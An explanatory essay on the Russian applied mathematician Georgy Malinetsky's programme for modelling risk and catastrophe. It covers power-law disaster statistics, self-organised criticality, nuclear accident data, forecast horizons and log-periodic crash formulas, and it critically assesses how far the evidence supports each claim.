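# Georgy Malinetsky on risk, complexity and the safety of technological systems

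## Malinetsky, the theory of self-organisation and the Russian risk programme

Georgy Malinetsky (born 1956) is a Russian applied mathematician. He heads the department for mathematical modelling of nonlinear processes at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. Since the late 1990s he and his co-authors have argued that earthquakes, reactor accidents, market crashes and political crises follow shared mathematical laws, and that complex technology creates dangers which ordinary reliability engineering misses. The work grew out of a collaboration between mathematicians, safety engineers and the Russian emergencies ministry. In recent years he has extended it to artificial intelligence.

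Malinetsky calls the field risk management, a term he uses to cover more than insurance or plant safety. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov (2001), in *Nonlinear Dynamics and the Problems of Prediction*, describe it as trading some dangers for others. People escaped cold and hunger by building power stations, and in exchange they took on polluted air and the hazards of nuclear energy. On this view, a society can choose its risks more or less well but can never eliminate risk.

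### From chemical waves to disasters

Malinetsky took a physics degree at Moscow State University in 1979. He then wrote both his theses (1982 and 1990) at the Institute of Applied Mathematics, according to the biographical note in Vorobyov, Malinetsky and Makhutov (2000), *Risk Management and Sustainable Development. Humanitarian Dimension*. That article also sets out most of the programme described below. The theses concern nonlinear media, whose response is not proportional to the disturbance they receive. In the cases he studied, substances react with one another while spreading by diffusion. Diffusion normally evens things out, as when ink disperses in water, but in some reacting mixtures it sets off irregular motion that never repeats. The author page *Malinetskii George G* of the journal *Izvestiya VUZ. Applied Nonlinear Dynamics* lists this "diffusion-induced chaos" first among his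 best-known results.

His teacher was Sergei Kurdyumov, the institute's director, who built a school around the study of blow-up, in which a quantity grows to infinity within a finite time. The simplest case is the equation du/dt = u², whose solution is u = 1/(t₀ − t). For a long while u barely changes, and then it grows without limit as t approaches t₀. No real quantity becomes infinite, because something breaks first or the equation stops applying. People who had spent years on such curves understandably began to look at crashes. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov thought they recognised such a curve, with oscillations on top, in the Dow Jones index before 1929 and in the chlorine content of spring water before the 1995 Kobe earthquake.

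Malinetsky's work moved away from physics, as shown by his publication list in the Math-Net.Ru database (under *Malinetskii, Georgii Gennad'evich*). In 1985 he was writing with Kurdyumov about the laser heating of metals. By 1995 his subjects included schools, settlement patterns and whether nonlinear dynamics could be the key to a theoretical history.

Synergetics, the German physicist Hermann Haken's name for the theory of self-organisation, made the move respectable. It studies how order arises among many interacting parts without outside direction. Certain chemical mixtures, for instance, pulse between two colours at regular intervals, and Malinetsky modelled oscillating reactions of this kind in the early 1990s. In this theory, an order parameter is one of the few variables that come to determine how the whole system behaves. Once an audience claps in step, for example, the tempo largely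 determines how each person claps. A bifurcation is a point at which the old course becomes unstable and several new ones open. A plastic ruler pressed from both ends stays straight up to a certain load, then bows to the left or right depending on a tiny unevenness.

Malinetsky's group applies these ideas to the technosphere, which is all the technology and infrastructure that people have built and depend on. In a northern city in January, for example, a power failure stops the pumps, and the city soon loses water and heat.

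A difficulty runs through everything Malinetsky has written on society. A mathematician can write down the equation for a ruler or a chemical reaction and calculate where stability ends, but nobody has the equation for a country. Yet Malinetsky, Akhromeeva and Toropygina, in *Managing the Safety of Complex Systems in the New Reality*, place the whole world at a bifurcation point because, they argue, financial capital came to dominate industrial capital and digital capital is now coming to dominate both. That may be a fair reading of recent history, but they calculate nothing, and "bifurcation" in such a passage means roughly what a historian means by "turning point".

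### Chernobyl, the "Safety" programme and the ministry

The programme's history comes mostly from its participants. Malinetsky and colleagues tell it in an essay in memory of Vladimir Kulba, a control theorist who worked on emergencies and died in 2024. In their account, the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 convinced the Academy that accidents were growing in scale along with the technosphere and that scientists had to understand a new generation of threats. The state set up the "Safety" research programme under Konstantin Frolov, director of the Academy's Institute of Machine Science. Nikolai Makhutov, a specialist in the strength of machines at the same institute, later ran it for many years on a smaller scale and played a leading part in a series on Russia's security that reached 68 volumes. The programme may have started more slowly than the essay suggests, since the earliest results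 in the reference list of *Provision of Safety* (Makhutov, Abrosimov and Gadenin, 2013) cover 1991 and 1992.

The "Safety" programme dealt with natural disasters and industrial accidents. Some participants proposed adding social instability, but this was rejected. Malinetsky and colleagues regret the decision because such instability brought down the Soviet Union, though they offer no reason to think a research programme would have prevented it. The refusal helps to explain why they insist so firmly in later work on treating natural, technical and social disasters together.

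New momentum came from the Ministry of Emergency Situations, which Russia created in the 1990s to handle civil defence and disaster relief. In 1998 Malinetsky issued two preprints. One, written with Alexei Potapov, introduced his approach to forecasting complex systems. The other, *Theory of Risk and Safety* (1998), called for a "mathematical theory of risk and safety" built on computer modelling and synergetics. His main evidence was that earthquakes, stock-exchange crises, snow avalanches and leaks of confidential information all show power laws, distributions in which very large events stay possible. The following year the government approved a federal programme, running to 2005, to reduce the risk of natural and technological emergencies. Its decree, the Government of the Russian Federation's *On the Federal Target Programme "Reducing Risks and Mitigating the Consequences of Emergencies"*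 (1999), made the ministry the programme's coordinator.

In 2000 Nauka, the Academy's publishing house, published the collective monograph *Risk Management: Risk. Sustainable Development. Synergetics*, which is more than 430 pages long. Malinetsky and colleagues describe its authors as leading Academy scientists and ministry specialists, including V. A. Vladimirov, Kulba and Malinetsky. Vorobyov and colleagues also list Yuri Vorobyov and S. S. Salov in their English references. The book was written to argue for nationwide scientific monitoring of hazards.

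The article of the same year had three authors, one from each side, so it shows what each side contributed. Vorobyov, the first deputy minister for emergencies, had taken part in relief operations in the former Soviet Union, the Balkans and Africa. He brought practical experience and, just as usefully, a customer for the research. Makhutov brought fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow until a structure fails, and the engineers' classification of accidents, which Malinetsky and Kurdyumov credit the "Safety" programme with promoting in Russia. Under it, a company deals with the accidents its designers planned for, and the ministry takes over when an accident exceeds the design. The remaining class, "hypothetical" accidents, seemed until recently too improbable to consider.

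Vorobyov and colleagues present the mathematicians' contribution as the next step in a history of safety thinking. Engineers first believed that good design and disciplined staff could make any system absolutely reliable. Once systems passed a certain complexity, engineers had to accept some probability of failure and try to lower it. The mathematicians add, from nonlinear dynamics, that these probabilities often obey definite laws and depend on the system's past and on the measures people have taken, so people can estimate and steer them. A reliability engineer might answer that failure rates were already known to rise with wear. The new claim would have to be that such laws also apply to nature and society.

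The article cites the monograph for this step and for several applications. One applies earthquake-forecasting methods to economic and social crises. Another concerns training. People often learn a difficult skill in jumps: performance levels off, climbs quickly, then levels off again. A plant operator makes such a jump when he or she stops watching single instruments and begins to judge the state of whole units at a glance. The authors model this with equations from ecology, treating a new skill that displaces an old one like a fitter species that displaces an earlier one from its niche. They conclude that selectors for dangerous jobs should measure how long a candidate takes to reach the next jump, and ignore how fast he or she picks up the basics. This recommendation could be tested, but the article reports no test of it.

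### A state that can last for centuries

The monograph's title uses "sustainable development" in a somewhat different sense from a company's environmental report. The Russian adjective, *ustoychivoye*, is also the word mathematicians use for a stable solution. Vorobyov and colleagues cite Gro Harlem Brundtland, whose UN commission made the phrase famous, but they treat sustainable development as a problem of steering. They want to find out how, and with what resources, people can bring the technosphere and society into a state in which both can exist safely for at least centuries, whereas present arrangements might last decades.

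They describe the research this would take as a loop. The first step is to establish what we want to achieve, including our values and the future people hope for. The second is to establish what we can do, within the "corridor" of changes that present technology and the biosphere allow. Comparing the two shows what we do not know. They want these gaps mapped systematically, with problems ranked by importance and by the resources a solution would need. The map is then used to decide what theory and studies are required. The results change the available means of protection, and perhaps the goals, and the loop begins again.

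The authors then concede that they could not follow it. Work on Russia's national security concept and on the federal risk programme had shown them how hard it was to agree on any long-term goal. Hardly anyone had yet applied synergetics to strategic risk, either, and its capabilities were "not entirely clear". So they started with the methods, trying them out to see what they could do, and revised the goals afterwards. This candid admission is a reason not to read the 2000 work as a finished theory.

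They argue that every complex system has basic cycles of cause and effect that keep it running. In the Sverdlovsk region the cycle is metallurgy, and in Bashkortostan it is petrochemicals. If the cycle breaks down, the regional economy stops, social troubles follow, and natural and industrial disasters become more likely. They therefore recommend spending civil-protection money first on projects that make these cycles more robust.

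This is a sensible warning against treating disasters one at a time, but it leaves out a good deal as a rule for spending. The article gives no method for deciding what belongs to a cycle, and no comparison with the lives the same money would save elsewhere. A petrochemical complex is also one of the more dangerous things a region can contain, so keeping it running may sometimes conflict with keeping people safe.

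### The table of critical indicators

Vorobyov and colleagues argue that Russia could not simply borrow risk management from abroad because the country was in an unprecedented state. More than 300,000 people had died of unnatural causes in 1999, and the population was shrinking by nearly a million a year. In such a crisis, they say, the order parameters of human safety change quickly, and natural and technical disasters become entangled with social ones.

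To show how deep the crisis went they reprint a table from a 1997 volume by sociologists at the Academy's Institute of Socio-Political Research. It compares 22 indicators for 1996 with values supposed to count as critical in world practice. Russia was on the wrong side in 20 of them. The exceptions are mental illness, where it sat just inside the limit (280 cases per thousand people against 284), and life expectancy, where the table has no limit at all, only the figures for some richer countries. A selection gives the flavour:

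| Indicator | "Critical" value | Russia, 1996 | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in industrial output since 1990 | 30–40% | 47% | "World practice", no derivation |
| Births per woman | 2.14–2.15 | 1.39 | Calculation: replacement of the population |
| Population over 65 | 7% | 11% | "World practice", no derivation |
| Alcohol per person per year | 8 litres | 15.5 litres | Expert judgement, World Health Organization |
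| Suicides per 100,000 people | 3 | 42 (1995) | Russia's own rate before 1917 |
| Spending on environmental safety, share of national product | 5% | 0.1% | German figure |
| Citizens who want radical political change | 40% | 43% | Expert judgement |

Vyacheslav Lokosov, one of the editors of the 1997 volume, originated the method. In *Assessing Socio-Economic Risks by the Method of Critical (Threshold) Indicators* (2021), he dates it to 1994 and explains that it applies the idea of a machine's maximum load to society. A few limits, such as the birth rate that keeps a population level, can be calculated. Most are matters of expert judgement, and Lokosov grants that politics and culture are the hardest cases.

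The limits have also changed. By 2021 Lokosov was using a critical value of 20 suicides per 100,000, citing the World Health Organization, instead of the older figure of 3. Russia's rate in the mid-1990s was about twice the new limit and fourteen times the old one. By 2019 it had fallen to 11.6, well below the new limit but still nearly four times the old one.

Other rows fail a simpler check against other countries. Sweden and Japan, the table's models of long life, both had a larger share of people over 65 than Russia did in 1996, and most of Western Europe had long had too few births to replace its population. These are real problems for a pension system, but they did not put Sweden on the edge of collapse.

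The table's last column lists likely consequences, but many of these restate the indicator, as when too few births lead to "no simple replacement of generations". The larger implied forecast was that a society so far past so many limits would break up or change its system, and that did not happen. Vorobyov and colleagues wrote in 2000 that 1996 had been relatively good compared with the present, but Russian output had been growing since 1999. Lokosov himself finds that most indicators were past the line between 1991 and 2000 and that the country then moved some way back from it, though its population was shrinking again from 2016.

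Glazyev and Lokosov, who supported the method, admitted in a statement to the Academy, *Critical Indicators of the Socio-Economic State of Russian Society*, that Russia had passed many limits without disintegrating. They attributed this to a delay between overload and the point of no return, and warned that the delay creates an illusion of safety. They also admitted that nobody could say how far, or for how long, a society can exceed a limit. Without those two numbers, no evidence could count against the method, because a collapse would confirm the limits and survival could always be attributed to the delay.

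Economists at Moscow's Financial University were harsher. Pobyvaev, Selivanov and Troshin (2018), in *Problems of Applying the Threshold-Value Method to Socio-Economic Systems*, object that the limits were never tied to particular consequences for particular people or industries, and don't account for how one part of an economy can make up for another. After more than twenty years of such lists, they write, researchers could recognise a crisis only once it had begun. They suspect that the limits were first used to "frighten" the government of the 1990s, and that ministries later pushed for limits that suited their own interests. They would keep the method, but watch how fast an indicator is moving and treat its limit as a reference point. Some of the research has turned to rates of change, including Mityakov's (2025) *A Method for Choosing Threshold Values for the Growth Rates of Economic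 Security Indicators*, which was still examining how to justify the limits.

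## Why complex systems have rare, very large accidents

In the tables of critical indicators, a country is in danger once it crosses a limit. The mathematicians in the programme asked how often accidents of each size happen and whether these frequencies follow a law.

Vorobyov and colleagues call the third stage in their history of safety thinking "probabilistic-deterministic". Engineers who merely accepted some probability of failure had arrived at figures such as one accident in 10 million years for a nuclear power station, which Malinetsky and Kurdyumov consider far too optimistic.

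Vorobyov and colleagues don't say where the threshold of complexity beyond which absolute reliability is out of reach lies, or how to measure it. Podlazov, a co-author of Malinetsky's, concedes in his survey *Self-Organised Criticality and Risk Analysis* (2001) that complexity has no strict definition. He separates complicated construction from complicated behaviour and uses the word only for behaviour. He then reasons that catastrophes are by nature unexpected or extraordinary, so a system that produces them must be complex. This is close to circular, and it gives an engineer no way to tell whether a new plant is past the threshold before an accident happens.

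Vorobyov and colleagues argue that the economy and the technosphere change quickly and irreversibly, and that each change opens new "windows of vulnerability". A city heated from one central plant is vulnerable in a way that a village with a stove in every house is not. Disasters also trigger one another. Malinetsky and colleagues give the example of Russia's municipal utilities, which had 5,000 breakdowns in 2023, twice as many as in 2021. They quote an estimate that the networks are 70–75% worn out (the official figure is 40%) and that emergency repairs use up the money meant for replacing them. The old pipes therefore stay in use, which makes further breakdowns more likely.

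### The bell curve and the power law

Malinetsky's main charge against conventional thinking is that it relies on the wrong distribution. In a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability density of a value x is

p(x) ∝ exp(−(x − M)²/2σ²),

where M is the average and σ (sigma) measures the typical spread. About 68% of values lie within one sigma of the average, 95% within two and 99.73% within three. Engineers' "three-sigma rule" is to neglect whatever lies further out. For people's heights this works well, since nobody designs doorways for visitors 2.5 metres tall.

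A power law has the form

p(x) ∝ x^−(1+a)

above some smallest size. The share of events larger than x then falls as x^−a. If a = 0.5, an event a hundred times larger is only ten times rarer. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov compare this to the world of the *Thousand and One Nights*, in which an ordinary person might well meet a thirty-metre jinn.

The exponent a determines how much one event can matter. Among n events, the largest is typically about n^(1/a) times the smallest. With a = 0.5, the largest of 100 events should be about 10,000 times the smallest, and doubling the record to 200 events raises that to about 40,000 times. If a is 1 or less, the average loss has no finite value, and the average calculated from the record keeps rising as the record lengthens because much larger events keep occurring. If a is above 1, the average settles down, and the largest event's share of the total shrinks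 as the record grows.

This arithmetic underlies Malinetsky's remark that a single event can match all earlier losses in its field and change the field's strategy. His examples are Chernobyl, Fukushima and the space shuttles. The shuttles are a poor example because the two losses were equal: *Challenger* and *Columbia* each carried seven people, and each accident destroyed one vehicle. Such losses can end a programme, but they are not evidence of a heavy tail, and the loss of one shuttle has an obvious upper limit.

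### Chain reactions and the sandpile

The bell curve arises when many small independent influences add up. Podlazov argues that the failures in a complex system depend on one another, so engineers are wrong to tacitly picture a disaster as an unlucky sum of small independent failures.

Dependence alone isn't enough, however. In a row of dominoes where each has a 90% chance of knocking over the next, the chance that a hundred more fall is about 1 in 38,000, and it keeps shrinking exponentially. A power law needs a branching chain reaction. Podlazov's example is an infection in which each case leads, on average, to m further cases. If m is below 1 the outbreak eventually dies out, and the probability that it kills exactly j people is roughly

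j^(−3/2) · exp(−bj), where b grows as (1 − m)².

The exponential factor cuts off the large outbreaks. As m approaches 1, b approaches zero and the cut-off size grows. Raising m from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it a hundredfold. At m = 1 only the power law remains, with a = 0.5.

But why should m sit at exactly 1? Self-organised criticality is an answer to this question, and its standard model is a sandpile on a grid, which the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed in 1987. The rules are short:

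1. Drop a grain on a random square.
2. If a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one grain to each of its four neighbours. Grains pushed over the edge of the grid are lost.
3. If a neighbour now holds four, it topples too. Continue until no square holds four or more, and count the topplings. That count is the size of the avalanche.
4. Drop the next grain.

At first the squares are nearly empty and few topple. Each toppling sets off fewer than one other on average, so sand builds up. When too many squares hold three grains, each toppling sets off more than one other on average, and avalanches run to the edge and carry sand away. The pile therefore settles between these two states, where m is close to 1, without anyone adjusting it. From then on, adding a grain may move nothing or start an avalanche across the whole grid, even though every grain is the same.

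Malinetsky and Kurdyumov use this to reinterpret official inquiries. Reports on the *Titanic*, Bhopal or Chernobyl typically describe a chain of unlikely coincidences so long that it would have been hard to arrange even deliberately. In a critical system, such long chains are normal. They count the biosphere, society, infrastructure and the military-industrial complex among such systems, but they don't identify the "sand" in any of them or show that it builds up slowly and drains away in avalanches.

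Podlazov warns that many complex systems show flicker noise, fluctuations whose strength at frequency f is roughly proportional to 1/f. Much of their activity is therefore very slow. However long people watch, some processes will not have had time to appear, so thirty years without an accident would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

### Floods, earthquakes and what the lines mean

The chief evidence in the 2000 article is a chart of deaths in tornadoes, floods, hurricanes and earthquakes in the United States from 1900 to 1990, with a fitted line for each. For floods the line is log N = 1.65 − 1.35F, and for earthquakes it is log N = −0.55 − 0.41F. F is the base-10 logarithm of the deaths in one event, and N is the number of events per year with at least that many deaths. This definition of F comes from the source of the data, *Scaling Laws for Natural Disaster Fatalities* (1995), by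 Nishenko and Barton of the US Geological Survey. The article's caption mistakenly calls F the logarithm of the average number of people killed each year.

Ten deaths means F = 1. The flood line then gives log N = 0.30, or two floods a year, and the earthquake line gives log N = −0.96, or one earthquake every nine years. Floods are about 18 times as frequent. At 1,000 deaths F = 3, and the lines give one such flood in 250 years and one such earthquake in 60, so earthquakes are now about four times as frequent. The lines cross at roughly 220 deaths. Nishenko and Barton's own estimates are close to these:

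| Disaster (United States) | Slope of the line | Years between events with 10 or more deaths | Years between events with 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes | 1.39 | 0.3 | 167 |
| Floods | 1.35 | 0.5 | 250 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 2 | 16 |
| Earthquakes | 0.41 | 9 | 67 |

The last column is partly extrapolation. Only one American earthquake in those ninety years, San Francisco in 1906, killed anything like 1,000 people.

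Vorobyov and colleagues conclude from the chart that "one and the same law" governs different phenomena. The lines are all straight, but their slope, the exponent a, is above 1 for some phenomena and below 1 for others. Barton and Tebbens (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Life and Economic Losses due to Natural Disasters*, explain that as a result, frequent small events cause most deaths from floods and tornadoes in the United States, while a few large ones cause most deaths from hurricanes and earthquakes. The warning about one overwhelming event therefore applies to hurricanes and earthquakes. An official who applied it to floods and prepared only for a very large one would neglect the smaller floods that cause most flood deaths.

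These patterns also depend partly on how people build. In Nishenko and Barton's worldwide comparison, the curves for Iran and Turkey break off between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Nishenko and Barton attribute this to mud-brick and rubble houses, which are so lethal in an earthquake that the death toll had already reached its practical maximum.

### How well the power laws survive testing

Podlazov wrote that disasters follow a power law with practically no exceptions. Most of the evidence at the time was data that looked like a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, but many other distributions also look straight on such a chart.

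In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) used a three-step statistical procedure instead of looking for a straight line on a graph. They estimated the power law's exponent and the value above which it holds, checked whether samples from a true power law would often fit as badly as the data did, and then compared the fit with those of other curves. They applied this to 24 data sets for which someone had proposed a power law. Seven failed the second step, including Californian earthquakes and American wildfires, two standard examples of self-organised criticality. The power law fitted clearly better than every alternative in only one case, the frequency of words in English text. For most of the others, a log-normal curve, which arises when many random factors multiply, fitted about as well.

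A later test found somewhat more support for power laws in natural hazards. Corral and González (2018), in *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, found an unbroken power law for Californian earthquakes, two joined power laws for earthquakes worldwide, and one that holds only up to a certain size for tropical cyclones. The log-normal again fit wildfires better. Some of the disagreement between studies is about method. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) notes that Clauset and colleagues studied 11 of the same phenomena as Newman had earlier but did not always find the same slope, partly because the two studies fitted different ranges and partly because every real system has a largest possible event.

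Malinetsky's practical advice not to cut off the tail still holds if the distribution is log-normal, since that can also have a very heavy tail. Extrapolation is harder to defend. Clauset and colleagues point out that two curves which are indistinguishable within the data can give enormously different frequencies for events larger than any yet seen, and those are the events a theory of catastrophes is meant to address. The case for a shared mechanism is hardest to defend, because even a perfect power law can have many different causes.

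### Designed systems

There are fewer data for technology. Clauset and colleagues examined 211 American blackouts between 1984 and 2002 and found the power law plausible, but they could not rule out a log-normal distribution, and only 59 of the blackouts were large enough to use in the fit. In Malinetsky's notation the exponent was about 1.3, on the milder side of 1. The worst blackout cut off 7.5 million customers, 14% of all the customers affected in those years.

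In *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999), Carlson and Doyle offered a rival explanation that suits power grids and other engineered systems better than the sandpile does. Their model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 squares, where a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The forester wants to keep as many trees as possible and knows that sparks are common in one corner and rare elsewhere. The best strategy is to build many firebreaks in that corner, leaving small clumps of trees, and few elsewhere, leaving huge ones. Most fires are therefore small, but occasionally a spark lands where sparks are rare and burns an enormous block. The fire sizes follow a power law, even though the sparks follow part of a bell curve and the forest is nowhere near a critical state.

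The two theories lead to different advice. In the sandpile, large avalanches come from the general state of the system and the details hardly matter, so an inspector who believes this theory would try to lower the load on the whole system. In the planned forest the details are decisive, because one missing piece of firebreak joins two blocks, and a forest planned for one pattern of sparks does badly under another. An inspector who believes this theory would look for the hazards the system's designers considered least likely. Carlson and Doyle conclude that a power law alone is not a sign of criticality. A weakness of their model, according to *Re-inventing Willis*, is that the generalised version gets its power law of failures only by assuming two other power laws.

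Nuclear power is the best technological example for Malinetsky's argument. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 incidents and accidents from 1946 to 2014 and estimated the cost of each in dollars, counting $6 million per death. Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the total cost. For accidents since 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they estimate an exponent of about 0.55, well within the range where the distribution has no finite average.

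The same data cast doubt on the idea that complexity alone produces such tails. Before 1980 the distribution of accident costs fell off exponentially, with no heavy tail, although the reactors were already complex machines. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the industry introduced control-room simulators and new emergency procedures. The median cost dropped from $283 million to $77 million, and the tail became much heavier. Wheatley and colleagues suspect that better safety suppressed moderate accidents but led to more extreme ones, though they also think that the industry began to report more small events. If they are right about safety, people can change the law that accidents follow, as the third stage of safety thinking holds, but here they changed it partly for the worse. The pattern also looks more like Carlson and Doyle's forest than like a sandpile.

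A second finding conflicts more directly with the sandpile model, in which a large avalanche is just a small one that did not stop. Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Urals form a separate cluster, with far larger radiation releases than would be expected from the smaller accidents. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings" and suggest that past a certain point an accident escalates out of control. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.04, from 15 events) and weaker still for costs, although a follow-up, *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), again classed the largest nuclear accidents as outliers.

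The estimate of one accident in 10 million years does look badly wrong. With 388 reactors running, one version of Wheatley and colleagues' model gives an accident as costly as Fukushima every 75 years, or once in about 29,000 reactor-years, though they stress how uncertain this is. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov blame the old figure on the bell curve, but that is probably not the main reason, because reactor safety analysts list sequences of failures and give each a probability. This method can fail when analysts miss a sequence or when failures turn out to be connected. Specialists in the method reply that many analyses cover only normal operation and faults that begin inside the plant, so they don't measure the total risk.

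The American sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a similar conclusion without using power laws. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are inevitable where a system's parts interact in ways its operators cannot foresee and where trouble spreads too fast for them to step in. An inspector can look for these two properties before anything goes wrong, which the complexity threshold does not allow. Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied with studies of aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have both properties but very few accidents. They credited constant training, backup for people as well as machines, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. These practices very likely prevent many accidents, but it is much harder to establish whether they also prevent the largest ones, because at a rate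 of one disaster in 29,000 reactor-years, almost any single plant, well run or badly run, would go its whole working life without one.

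## Forecasting disasters and deciding what to do about them

An official can use a power law to work out how often large floods come, but not when the next one will come. Malinetsky's work on forecasting addresses timing, and begins by explaining why, for many systems, nobody can predict it far in advance.

### The forecast horizon

In a chaotic system, two states that start almost alike move apart exponentially. An initial error δ₀ grows to about δ₀·e^(λt) after a time t, where λ (the Lyapunov exponent) measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. The forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some tolerable limit Δ. This happens at the forecast horizon,

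T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ₀).

The forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the initial measurements. Suppose errors double every two days and the measurements are a thousand times more accurate than the forecast has to be. About ten doublings use up that margin, so the horizon is about 20 days. Instruments a thousand times more accurate still would extend it only to about 40 days.

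The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz found this behaviour in 1963 in a model of air convection with only three variables. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov put the limit of prediction at about three weeks for the weather and a month for the ocean. When the Academy's governing board, the presidium, discussed their paper at the end of 2000, Malinetsky brought a toy pendulum. A simple model can predict where the toy's small balls will be after five swings of the large one, but not after sixty.

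Yuri Izrael asked Malinetsky whether the limit came from missing information, missing theory or a matter of principle. Malinetsky replied that it was a matter of principle. Another academician, Robert Nigmatulin, thought that much uncertainty came from thresholds and from using seven or eight equations to describe a process with billions of parameters. Malinetsky agreed that these causes were important, but pointed out that Lorenz's model has neither and is still unpredictable. For a power station or a country, though, Nigmatulin's causes may well matter more than chaos does.

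Malinetsky explained that to measure the pendulum's forecast horizon, one records its motion until it passes close to an earlier state, then sees how quickly the two stretches of path diverge. A pendulum returns close to earlier states many times in an afternoon, but a national economy hardly ever does, so the term "forecast horizon" is usually only a metaphor when applied to society.

Georgy Golitsyn reminded the meeting that meteorologists can forecast further ahead if they predict averages over longer periods and larger areas, and asked whether other fields had examples of this. Malinetsky answered with what he called the planner's paradox, that a strategy that is excellent over five years may be ineffective over ten and criminal over twenty. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't answer Golitsyn's question. Malinetsky could have given his own power laws as an example.

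### Channels and jokers

People manage to live sensibly even though they can't predict far ahead. Vorobyov and colleagues explain this by saying that people don't predict "in general", but in particular situations where only a few variables matter. Calculating harder can't be the explanation, because signals travel through the nervous system about a million times more slowly than through a personal computer, as Vorobyov and colleagues note.

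Malinetsky calls a region of a system's possible states a channel (*ruslo*, literally a riverbed) if a few variables are enough for a good forecast there. A joker is a region where the system can jump to a quite different state. The name comes from the playing card that can stand for any other.

Malinetsky and Potapov (1998), in *Channels and Jokers*, start from how much data a forecast needs. For a system with d important variables and N past observations, a simple local forecast has a relative error of roughly N^(−2/d). With 1,000 observations, the error is 0.1% for two variables, about 6% for five and 25% for ten. Reducing the ten-variable error to 1% would require ten billion observations. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov say that even the toy pendulum requires at least ten variables.

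So the forecaster has to look for places where fewer will do. Write the system's rule of motion as x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where x stands for all n variables together. Malinetsky and Potapov suppose that in some region G this rule splits into

f(x) = f₁(Px) + γ·f₂(x), with γ much smaller than 1.

Here P selects a few variables, or combinations of them, and discards the rest. As long as the system stays in G, the second term is small enough to drop, and the forecaster can follow only the selected variables, u, using a reduced model called the channel: u(t+1) ≈ P·f₁(u(t)). When the system leaves G, this term grows and the reduced model stops working. A simple description must then use probabilities, such as the probability that the system will enter another channel, return to an earlier part of the same one, or land in a second joker.

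Malinetsky and Kurdyumov give the example of a small bank. While business is normal, its owner can run it by watching a few figures. As losses mount, the bank enters the joker region, where the owner may stage a grand presentation at the Hilton to attract new clients (with probability p₁), declare bankruptcy (p₂) or flee abroad with the remaining cash (p₃). Each choice puts the bank in a completely different state, and the earlier figures don't determine which one the owner will make. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov compare the joker region to the stage of an illness when therapy no longer works and only surgery can help.

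Malinetsky and Potapov tested the idea on an artificial system. They coupled a chaotic system of two variables to another of six, but only while the first variable of the smaller system was negative. While it was positive, the smaller system ran on its own, which made that half of the plane a channel. They tried to predict each point in a series of observations from its nearest neighbours. Plotted in two dimensions, the well-predicted points clearly marked out the channel. When they used six dimensions, the test almost failed to find it.

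This shows that a channel can be detected if one already knows which variables to look at. Malinetsky and Potapov say that, because of their choice of observable, they did not have to search for these variables, and that in real problems "the situation will be worse". The example also shows that some jokers are gaps in a model, which a better model would shrink. The full eight-variable system was deterministic throughout and looked partly random only to someone watching two of the variables.

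For safety work, it is crucial to know when a channel is about to end. Malinetsky and Kurdyumov raise this problem and offer a partial answer from plasma physics. In certain models, a quantity fluctuates irregularly and very occasionally leaps to a huge peak. Well before the leap, a slowly changing variable shows that the system has entered a dangerous zone. In 2000 researchers were still looking for such precursors in real systems, and without them people can call any surprise a "joker" after it happens.

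### A formula for crashes

R. F. Ganiev, who worked on nonlinear mechanics, told the presidium that synergetics had fine analogies but no common models, mechanisms or methods. The paper under discussion did contain one candidate for a common model, a formula from the physicists Didier Sornette and Anders Johansen:

I(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^m · [1 + C·cos(ω·log(t_c − t) − φ)].

I(t) is the logarithm of the Dow Jones index in one case and of the chloride concentration in spring water in the other. The remaining symbols are seven numbers that the analyst adjusts until the curve fits:

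- t_c is the critical time, when the crash or earthquake is due.
- A is the value the curve would reach at t_c.
- B is negative for a rising curve. As t_c approaches, the term B(t_c − t)^m shrinks to zero and the curve climbs towards A.
- m sets the shape of the climb. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble*, a 2019 application of the formula, explains that m must be above 0 for the price to stay finite and below 1 for there to be a singularity. The curve then gets steeper and steeper, and is vertical at t_c.
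- C is the relative size of the oscillations, ω determines how fast they crowd together, and φ shifts them along.

The oscillations are "log-periodic", meaning that each takes up the same share of the remaining time. Johansen, in *Comment on recent claims by Sornette and Zhou*, gives typical values of m ≈ 0.33 and ω ≈ 6.36, based on more than 30 cases. With that ω, the remaining time shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next, so peaks might come 27, 10, 3.7 and 1.4 months before the end.

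Vorobyov and colleagues conclude from the two fits that the 1929 crash had been building for at least four years and the Kobe earthquake for about two, and that both curves are solutions of equations nobody has yet written down. But Sornette, Johansen and their co-workers published the fits in 1996 and 1997, when the dates of both events were already known. A curve with seven adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of bumpy rise. To show that this rise is a warning sign, one would also have to count how often it appeared in a market or a spring without a crash or an earthquake following.

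There is also no shared mechanism. For markets, Sornette and Johansen assume that traders copy their neighbours more and more closely, which raises the chance of a crash, and that prices must rise ever faster to compensate investors for this risk. This explanation doesn't apply to chloride ions in groundwater. Strained rock might produce a similar curve for other reasons, but then the resemblance alone would not justify Vorobyov and colleagues' proposal to carry a forecasting method from one field to the other.

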